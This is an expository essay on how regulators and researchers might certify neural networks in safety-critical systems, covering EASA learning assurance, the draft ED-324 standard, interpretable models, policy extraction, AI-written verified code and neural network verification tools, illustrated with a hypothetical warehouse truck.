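Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose a route for Level C. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and the paper's example is a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They do not look inside the network. They say the manufacturer needs to trace only the dataset used to certify the model and what is needed to rebuild it, including its architecture and weights. An assessor can then reconstruct the exact model and repeat the tests.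 They consider records of the training data good practice, but less critical for certification, because many different models could come from the same data.

This works only if the developers have no access to the certification data. A separate team holds back part of the data from every collection campaign, and no landing may contribute images to both the training set and the certification set. When the model fails a test, the developers are told only what kind of situation it failed in, since they could otherwise train it on the images that caused the failure.

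In the example, developers used 28,442 images for training, 5,000 of them synthetic, and another 4,067 to choose between versions of the model. The certification set had 3,488 images from nine flights. The model was allowed at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. Nine flights were too few to show that it met this limit, so the researchers estimated the failure rate by running the model on simulated approaches at varying distances and angles. They stopped the procedure early to illustrate what happens when a model misses its target. The estimate was about 58 failures in 10,000.

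One remedy was to switch on the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performed well enough. The manufacturer meets the threshold without changing the code or the weights, by narrowing the conditions in which it promises that the system works. The certificate then covers only those conditions.

The weak point in this proposal is the training data. Durand and colleagues want proof that no certification image was used in development, but an assessor without a record of the training data must take the manufacturer's word for this. Their own detector also started from weights that others had trained on large public image collections. They recommend tracing such models too, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that two artefacts are sufficient.

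The training data also help to interpret the test results. Xwing deliberately trained its network on every runway its cargo airline was expected to use, and called this "healthy" overfitting. That is sensible for an airline with fixed routes, but good results on those runways are weak evidence of how the network would perform on a runway it has never seen. An assessor needs to know which runways were in the training set to tell whether a test measured performance on familiar runways or new ones.

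### What EASA proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes the training data in what certification should cover. It introduced the term "learning assurance" for evidence that would replace tracing requirements to code. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted assurance to focus more on whether the data were correct and representative, and on the learning process and its verification. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) justifies this much as Delseny and colleagues do, by arguing that nobody can separate a learned model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

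EASA published its first proposal for binding requirements, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act and sets out general specifications for all of aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation-training publisher Halldale, EASA describes the proposal as covering the whole life of a system, starting with the conditions in which it will operate.

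The applicant must define this operating domain first. For the warehouse truck, it would include the lighting, the floor surfaces, the range of speeds, and the positions in which people may appear, such as standing, kneeling or half hidden by a shelf. The inspector can then compare the data with this definition, and the manufacturer makes no promises about how the truck will behave outside it.

The data for training, choosing between models and final testing must then represent that domain. The applicant has to show where the data came from, keep the three sets independent of each other, and check the quality of the data and any labels the method needs. If the truck's domain includes kneeling workers and the data contain none, an inspector can find the omission before anyone runs a test. A test score of 99.9% would not reveal it, because the test images would probably lack kneeling workers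 too.

Training and the trained model each need their own evidence. An earlier report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which Durand and colleagues summarise, shows the process as a W. In the first V of the W, developers train the model and verify it repeatedly until it performs well enough. In the second, they convert it into software for the real machine and verify it again. The second check is necessary because conversion often rounds the weights or merges layers to save computing time, so a model that met its threshold on the developers' computers may miss it on the truck. In its conference paper, EASA asks for evidence of performance, robustness and generalisation, which is the ability to do well on inputs that were not in the training data.

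After approval, the operator has to monitor the system. EASA wants measurable performance indicators, ways of detecting when performance departs from them, and records that investigators can trace. If the warehouse installs new lighting and the truck begins to miss people, the monitoring should reveal it. The manufacturer can then retrain the network offline and introduce the new weights through a documented change process.

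### The limits EASA has set

The proposal does not allow a certified safety-related system to go on learning in service. All the evidence in the process concerns one set of weights, so it would no longer apply to a truck that adjusted its weights overnight. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, and wants separate assurance methods for the two. The UK's Military Aviation Authority warns in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) that adaptive systems with safety functions would pose significant certification challenges until engineers better understand how to assure them.

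EASA also limits, for now, how serious the consequences of a learned system's failure may be. The proposal covers only two of its three levels of AI for end users: Level 1, where the system assists a person, and Level 2, where it cooperates with a person who supervises it. These levels describe how work is divided between people and machines and are unrelated to DO-178C's letters. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the techniques in scope include supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, where the system looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

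A driverless truck would fall outside these limits, at least if it drove without supervision. It would probably come under Level 3, advanced automation, which EASA addressed in Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. According to EASA's announcement (2026), this version also adds reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and the consultation on it ended on 12 August 2026.

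Reinforcement learning fits poorly into a process that begins with data requirements. As Delseny and colleagues point out, the system's own actions determine which situations it encounters during training. If the truck learns in a simulator to keep away from narrow aisles, it will gather little experience of them, however carefully the engineers modelled them. An inspector would have to examine the simulator and the scoring rule as closely as they would a supervised system's dataset.

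Binding rules are still some way off. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

### The unfinished industry standard

EASA's proposals state what applicants have to show, and an industry standard is meant to explain how to show it. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and the American standards body SAE International has been drafting it since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

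The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, a unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Assessors treat this unit as a single object, while the conventional software around it stays under DO-178C. The Level D argument forces weights into a category made for something else, and this arrangement avoids that.

In August 2025 the committee presented its plans to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first edition of the standard would cover only supervised learning with frozen weights. For aircraft, it would cover only functions up to Level C, so manufacturers could not use it for functions that the safety assessment placed at Level A or B. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026.

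It missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning has a target of June 2027. For now, an applicant who wants to certify a neural network above Level D has no finished industry standard to follow and must agree a method with the regulator case by case.

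### A legal argument against relying on source code

Computer scientists and legal scholars reached a similar conclusion about source code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) considers decisions such as who gets a visa or whom the tax authorities audit, and argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that such a decision was fair.

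Disclosing source code is insufficient because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and because published code may differ from the code that produced a particular decision. With machine learning, the code reveals the learning method but not the rule the system learned from its data. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by showing tax evaders how to avoid an audit.

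They consider it unnecessary because cryptography can also hold the authority to its rule. Before it knows who will apply, the authority publishes a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which hides the rule but prevents the authority from changing it later without being found out. For each decision, the authority then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that the committed rule, applied to this applicant's data, gives this result, without revealing the secret information behind it. Where the rule involves chance, as in a visa lottery, the authority must also show that it could not manipulate the random numbers.

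Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the authority fixed one procedure in advance and applied it to everyone. The method can cover a neural network, because the envelope can contain the weights as well as the code. It also requires the weights to stay fixed while the decisions are made, because a rule that changed between Monday's applicants and Friday's would no longer be one procedure. EASA bans learning in service for much the same reason.

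But a system can apply a bad rule consistently. The truck with w = 1 and b = −30 applies the same two numbers to every obstacle, and its manufacturer could commit to them in advance and prove that the truck used them each time. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity is only a foundation, and want designers to build in other verifiable properties, such as non-discrimination. Regularity greatly helps an applicant who suspects that an official made an exception against her, but it does little for the warehouse inspector, who needs to know whether the rule itself is safe.

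### Evidence about training is indirect

Critics can make a similar complaint about learning assurance. An inspector wants to know what a network will do, but a well-chosen dataset and a careful training record show only how it was made. Vidot and colleagues concede that training can introduce unexpected behaviour which the usual development activities neither measure nor prevent. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose processing people cannot understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation, a view that would rule out an unreadable model however well its data were documented.

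Delseny and colleagues describe several sources of error in machine learning. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right behaviour exactly, the dataset is only a sample of the situations that can occur, and training may stop at weights that are not the best available for that dataset. An applicant can document its efforts to address each of these by justifying the architecture, checking the data against the operating domain and recording the training runs. This process evidence shows that the applicant took care, but not how large the remaining error is.

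Defenders can reply that aviation has always relied on this kind of evidence. DO-178C defines assurance as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence in a product or process, and it does not require manufacturers to measure how often their software will fail. The comparison is only partly fair, because writing software produces code that can be read by an independent reviewer, who therefore has a good chance of discovering a careless process. Carelessness in training is harder to detect because the resulting file of weights looks much like any other.

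The better defence is that learning assurance combines process evidence with direct tests of the finished model, and each makes up for some of what the other lacks. The tests measure what the model does in the situations they contain. The data records show which situations those are, and so where the test results stop being informative. An inspector who knows that the truck's test set had 4,000 images of standing workers and none of kneeling ones can refuse approval, or confine the truck to areas where nobody kneels. Neither the code nor the test score would have justified that decision. For the situations that the tests do contain, a good score is stronger evidence when there are more tests and they more closely resemble real use.

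The limits on criticality suggest that the regulators and the standards committee do not yet trust this combination with the most dangerous functions. In aviation, a failure that could kill even a small number of passengers normally calls for Level B or higher. By that measure, a network whose mistake could make the truck run over a worker would be too critical for the first edition of ED-324. The Military Aviation Authority describes an architecture in which safety monitors built by traditional methods keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds. For the truck, such a monitor is the runtime check again, and it makes the network less critical only if the monitor can locate people without the network.

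## The view that only systems people can read should be certified

The inspector could also apply the standard exactly as written. If nobody can read how the network sets the truck's speed, the truck fails, and the manufacturer must replace the network with something readable or keep the truck away from people. Supporters of this view agree that a network's behaviour comes from its weights, and conclude that nobody should use a network where the stakes are high.

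The best-known argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. Many developers keep the black box and add a second model to explain its outputs. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, a judge cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%.

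Rudin disputes developers' usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy requires giving up readability, particularly for structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, like age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data.

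### Three rules against 130 factors

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin compares it with a list that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person meets any of these conditions, and otherwise predicts none:

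- he is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that CORELS's lists were right in 66.5% of cases on average over ten test sets, and COMPAS in 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two percentage points between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate.

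CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The comparison used λ = 0.005, so an extra rule was included only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the cases. A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

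COMPAS isn't a neural network, which weakens this as evidence against them. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The tie shows that a secret formula did no better than a public one. Both were wrong in a third of cases and wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. A defendant who can read the rules can at least see that age and prior offences produced the prediction, and argue about whether they should.

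The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why such ties are common. Whether someone will default on a loan is partly a matter of chance, so no model can predict it perfectly, and many different models predict it about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. If there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. Developers therefore have a reason to look for a simple model, though they may not find one.

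Rudin proposes a legal rule that would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. Either rule would still allow a black box that outperformed every interpretable alternative, although Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed one.

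### Turning a network into a decision tree

A manufacturer that has already trained a network can use it as a teacher for something simpler. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a method called VIPER that produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. For the truck, it would work like this:

1. The network drives, and a program records each situation and the action the network chose.
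2. For each situation, the program estimates how much future score the truck would lose by taking the worst action instead of the best. With a person 4 metres ahead, the two values might be 10 and 100, a loss of 90. In an empty aisle they might be 98 and 100, a loss of 2.
3. The program draws a training sample in proportion to these losses, so a record with the person is 45 times as likely to be drawn as one of the empty aisle. A standard algorithm fits a tree to the sample.
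4. The tree drives. It makes mistakes that the network would not, and so reaches new situations. The program adds these to the data, with the action the network would have taken in each.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the tree that performed best.

The weighting in step 3 keeps the tree small because it focuses the tests on situations where a mistake has serious consequences. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) for a perfect score. An earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967.

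| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree is a different policy from the network, even when their scores are equal. Bastani and colleagues gave an automatic solver the tree and the physics of a simplified Pong, and the solver found a case in which the tree fails. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, although the network handled that case correctly. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The solver took less than five seconds. An inspector could ask for a repair like this in a tree or in hand-written code, but not in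 a file of weights.

The truck must therefore run the tree that the inspector approved. If the manufacturer certifies the tree but still uses the network to control the truck, the tree is only an explanation of the kind Rudin criticises. If the truck chooses a speed ten times a second and the tree matches the network on 99% of choices, the two would differ about once every ten seconds. Supporters of the view can accept that the truck must run the tree, but the manufacturer then has to test the tree afresh. The tree may also perform worse than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree cannot approximate the network well.

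### Having an AI system write the code

The manufacturer could instead ask a language model to write the driving program. The model's weights are unreadable too, but they don't matter once the code is finished, because the truck runs only the code. The inspector can treat the program like code from a programmer they have never met.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, tried this on six Atari games. A language model wrote a Python program that chose each move, received a record of how the program had played, and revised it. In Pong, one version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points. The model saw that the paddle kept arriving late, so it changed the target to

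predicted height = current height + 5 × change in height per time step

and made the paddle follow the target more closely. The next game ended 18 points ahead. A reviewer can understand this change in a minute.

On three of the six games, the programs beat neural networks trained for 20 million steps, but they lost on the other three, including Pong. The scores are the best single game from each run, so they don't show how reliably the programs play. In more than two thirds of the games played, the program scored below its earlier best in the same run, which is a reason to freeze and certify one particular version.

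The method becomes less readable when a machine needs continuous commands. For the half-cheetah, the language model wrote formulas for features such as posture and leg position, and a search procedure then fitted a table of numbers to convert those features into forces on the joints. The resulting controller scored 3,959. A reviewer can read which features the controller uses, but the fitted table is a small set of weights.

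Some AI-written code already does important work. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule written by its AlphaEvolve system had run in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. It listed readability among the rule's advantages, because engineers can debug the rule and predict what it will do. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) proposes AI-written controllers as an alternative to neural networks where safety matters.

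Manufacturers can also have such code proved correct. In Dafny, a programming language built for this, the programmer specifies what a program must do, and a verifier checks that the code does it for every permitted input. A common benchmark, DafnyBench, has 782 programs for which an AI system must supply the hints that the verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the best result at the benchmark's release was 68%. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a result of 92.7%.

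Writing both the program and the proof is harder, and success depends heavily on the language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a test that counted a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The success rates were 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus (a verifier for the widely used language Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. GPT-5 was the best single model on the Verus and Lean tasks, and newer models have overtaken it, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

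### Programs that are readable but hard to understand

The half-cheetah's tree contains 4,878 tests. Anyone can follow one decision through it, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through such a tree themselves, so they cannot really explain its choices.

Short programs can be obscure too. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents this rule for ordering jobs in a factory as readable:

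1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If the sum is positive, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. AO reflects how many operations are available, and ST reflects how much their durations vary. A manager can see that more variation makes the program less likely to apply this rule, but would struggle to say why the coefficient for variation is 1.84 rather than 1.5. The researchers leave tests with human readers to future work.

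Supporters can answer that a reviewer seldom needs the whole program at once. In Bastani and colleagues' comparison of tree sizes, no tree was more than 16 levels deep, so even the 769-node Pong tree reaches each decision after a few tests. Software can check the rest. It took under three seconds per situation to find how far the inputs could shift before that tree changed its move, while a tool for checking networks took between 12 seconds and more than an hour. But if the inspector relies on software to check the tree, the standard no longer requires a person to understand it.

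An authority could set a maximum size instead. Rudin's idea of a simple model is one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. In Pong, a limit of 127 nodes would have lowered the score by one point, to 20 out of 21. A limit of 31 nodes would have lowered it to 0, a draw. For the truck, somebody would have to decide how many extra collisions to accept in exchange for a shorter program, and the sources contain no method for deciding this.

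### Images and language

VIPER's Pong tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle as numbers, not the screen image, and the programs in *Code to Control* receive similar lists of objects. In the warehouse, something would have to turn camera images into such a list, and nobody knows a short program that recognises people as well as a neural network does.

Rudin's own theory predicts this. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so randomness does little to limit what a complex model can gain. In her 2025 paper, Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language.

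Rudin had earlier replied by building networks that show part of their reasoning. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. With a network like this, the inspector could see that the truck had matched a shape to a stored picture of a kneeling worker. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and nobody can tell from reading it why it rated a worker's jacket as closer to a cardboard box.

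The stricter reply is to do without image recognition. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable for safety-critical systems to work from measured quantities instead of images. The truck would then rely on its laser scanner again and lose time slowing down for every shelf. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but giving up image recognition is much harder to defend in a medical scanner if the readable alternative misses tumours that a network would have found. In that case a ban would harm the patients it was meant to protect, whereas Rudin's proposal would let the hospital use the network.

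### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may require too little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification says only that the result must be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

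They then reproduced an earlier system for generating verified programs, using the model Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% placed no condition on the result, so the verifier had not established that they gave the right answer.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 on another. Some of these failures may come from translating the programs into Rust or from mistakes in the tests.

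A specification can also leave out how fast the program must run, so verified software could compute the right speed for a truck two seconds too late to avoid hitting a worker. AxDafny produced verified solutions for 52 of 100 harder tasks, but only 6 of them passed the ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 used too much memory.

Supporters' practical remedy is to test the specification as well. Software turns the specification into a program and checks that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The wrong answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would expose the weak specification at once. When Vempaty and colleagues applied this and related checks to 1,316 programs that were already verified and had passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed.

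For the truck, the authority could write the specification itself, since the warehouse rule takes one sentence. The proof would still depend on assumptions about the floor, the brakes and how people move. Bastani and colleagues proved that their pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics. Such assumptions are at least written down, so an inspector can check them, for example by seeing whether the floor is dry when the proof assumes it always is.

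### Opacity as a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll, also the lead author of *Accountable Algorithms*, disputes the idea that some systems are black boxes by nature. He argues that people choose a system's purpose, set its requirements and decide that it is good enough to use, so they must have had reasons, and an authority can demand them. In his view, an advertising company that cannot say why it showed someone a particular advertisement has chosen not to build a system that can explain this. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice by whoever controls it.

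COMPAS fits this account well, since its owner's secrecy is the main reason it is hard to inspect. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* generalises the point, describing three kinds of opacity, only one of which is technical.

If opacity is a choice, an authority can require developers to avoid it, which supports Rudin's case. But Kroll would have authorities examine the design records and measure the results rather than insist on readable code, and he repeats the earlier paper's doubts about disclosing code. He gives the example of a lender's model that relies on a correlation between dressing well and repaying loans. Kroll says a reviewer should reject that model however strong the correlation, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

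The news organisation ProPublica had no access to the COMPAS formula, but by comparing scores with later arrests it found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Kroll cites this as a successful audit. Rudin objects to ProPublica's further claim that the formula itself depended on race, which the results could not establish. Someone would have to read the formula to settle what caused the disparity.

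Kroll's position is weakest where a developer has acted carefully and still cannot explain a failure. A truck's maker may have good records and sound tests but not know why the network failed to respond to one kneeling worker. Kroll accepts that a mistake alone is not malpractice, and that what counts as responsible enough behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored". Rudin's reporting rule would at least help to identify opacity that could have been avoided. Under it, a lender would have to publish the accuracy of the best readable model beside that of its own, which would show how much accuracy it had gained by using a model that nobody can read.

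## Whether the weights can be inspected or verified in place of code

If an inspector could check weights as thoroughly as a reviewer checks code, the standard could apply to the weights directly, and the choice between written safeguards, learning assurance and readable programs would matter much less. The EU AI Act allows notified bodies to examine a trained model and its parameters in some cases. How much they could learn from the parameters depends on two fields of research. Neural network verification uses software to prove that a network has a stated property, while interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers do.

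### Proving a property for every input

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output. The tool must determine whether the property holds for every input in the set. For the truck's braking network, the set could be all distances from 20 to 25 metres, and the property could be that the output y is above 0, which makes the truck brake. A test checks one of these distances, while a proof must cover them all.

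A verification tool is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample (an input for which the property fails). Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of PyRAT, a French verification tool, describe it as sound, and as complete for networks built from the function max(0, ·).

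The simplest sound method is called interval bounds. It replaces every number in the calculation with the lowest and highest values that number could take. The safe truck's network computes y = max(0, w·x + b) with w = −1 and b = 30. For distances from 20 to 25 metres, the steps are:

1. Multiplying x by −1 gives a value between −25 and −20.
2. Adding 30 gives a value between 5 and 10.
3. Replacing negative values with 0 changes nothing, so y is between 5 and 10.

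Since y is always above 0, the truck brakes at every distance in the range. For the dangerous truck, with w = 1 and b = −30, the same steps give a value between −10 and −5, so y = 0. This proves that it never brakes in that range. The method can distinguish two trucks that a code review could not.

### Why proofs become expensive

Interval bounds can be too loose to prove something true. Consider this calculation for values of x from 0 to 1:

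max(0, x) − max(0, x)

The answer is always 0, but the method bounds each term separately. Each term can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the method gives a lowest value of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest value of 1 − 0 = 1. Reaching either extreme would require one term to be 1 while the other is 0, which cannot happen because both depend on the same x. The bounds are sound, but a tool that used them could not prove even that the result stays below 0.5.

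One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. With two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the method gives bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 for each. With four ranges, the bounds shrink to −0.25 and 0.25, which is enough for the proof.

Splitting also finds the flaw in the larger braking network, which passed its tests but fails to brake at 24.5 metres. For distances from 20 to 25 metres, interval bounds put the network's output between 0 and 30, so they cannot prove that it brakes. If the tool splits the range at 24 metres, it can prove that the output stays between 6 and 10 for distances from 20 to 24 metres. Any failure must then lie between 24 and 25 metres, and testing the midpoint, 24.5 metres, produces a counterexample.

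This works well for a network with one input, but each added input multiplies the number of combinations to check. Splitting each of five inputs into four ranges gives 1,024 combinations. A tiny colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and splitting each of them into just two ranges gives a number of combinations that is 925 digits long.

Tools for image networks therefore often split the problem into cases based on what each max function does instead. Each max(0, ·) either passes its input on or returns 0. Once the tool has fixed which of these happens for each function, only multiplication and addition remain, and the calculation is much easier to bound. In the example above, x is never negative, so both terms equal x and the result is x − x = 0. But if 20 of these functions could do either, there are 1,048,576 cases. Good tools avoid checking most of them individually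 by discarding a whole group as soon as a bound settles the result for that group.

No known method can quickly decide, for every network, whether a counterexample exists. The problem is NP-complete, so such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a set of test problems that shows the connection. Manino started with logic puzzles that ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, and turned each puzzle into a small network whose output reaches 1, for permitted inputs, only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that handled every such network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The worst case may not arise in practice, and four tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems in 2026.

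### What the tools can handle

Those problems were part of an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It solved 2,575 in 2025, when the main track had 16 sets of problems instead of 24.

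A tool solves a problem by either proving that the network has a property or finding a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, an inspector learns nothing. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, so in more than a third of the solved problems the network lacked the property. An inspector could use both kinds of result, since a counterexample is a specific input that the manufacturer has to explain.

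| Network | Parameters | Property | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Limits on the output for ranges of 5 inputs | 186 of 186 solved (139 proofs, 47 counterexamples) |
| Two vision transformers, with two and three layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after a tiny change to every pixel | 200 of 200 reported as proved; next best tool 123 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 36 of 45 solved, all counterexamples |
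| Image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 proved |

The competition would seldom expose a tool that reported false proofs on the vision transformer problems, because the team that proposed those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT, the tool with 200 proofs, gave 10 wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, so 123 is the safer figure.

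The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. No tool proved anything about the traffic sign networks, which are much smaller than the largest network. Each problem for the largest network concerns changes to one photograph, and some allow only a single pixel to change, so proving 18 such properties shows very little about what the network does with other photographs.

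Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the competition's largest network and about a million times as many as the vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to its own. The competition's largest network had 138 million parameters in both 2025 and 2026, so the higher number of solved problems does not show that the tools can handle larger networks.

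Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed six image networks trained in this way. One was trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in every pixel. It labelled 57% of unchanged test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 35% that the correct label would not change under such alterations. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

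An authority would have to trust the verification tool as well. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. The organisers want to eventually require every tool to supply full proofs that separate software could check. The authority would then need to trust only the checking software, which can be much simpler than the tools themselves.

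### Properties that nobody can write down

If the truck's network receives measured distances and speeds, the inspector can state the warehouse rule exactly: for every input with a person at 3 metres or less, the output speed must be at most 1 metre per second. The aircraft results suggest that tools can prove whether a network with around 13,000 parameters follows a rule like this. A proof would be better evidence than a test score because it covers every input the rule applies to and does not depend on a reviewer noticing a mistake. The manufacturer would have to run the tool again after each retraining.

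A camera makes this much harder, because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show a person within 3 metres. Most image problems in the competition therefore check robustness, meaning whether the label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. A proof of robustness does not show that the label is right. If the network mistakes a kneeling worker for a box, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake when the picture is slightly brighter.

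In one set of problems, a generator network draws a picture from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool must prove that the estimate stays close to the original distance. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. This approach lets the inspector state the property in metres instead of pixels. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so the specification depends on the generator's weights, which nobody can read.

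Text presents a similar difficulty. In another set, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the researchers draw a box around the numbers for several versions of the same sentence. The tool then tries to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box the same way. α,β-CROWN found proofs for 418 boxes and counterexamples for 662. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

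Legal duties are harder still to express, and nobody can currently write "behaves lawfully" as a property of inputs and outputs. For a network that scores job applicants, a tool could try to prove that changing only the applicant's sex never changes the score. But a network with that property could still give lower scores to everyone with a career break, which might disadvantage far more women than men. Whether this is unlawful may depend on the whole group of applicants and on the employer's reasons, neither of which is in the input. A precise substitute for the legal duty would be as open to dispute as one for the purchasing agent's duty of fairness.

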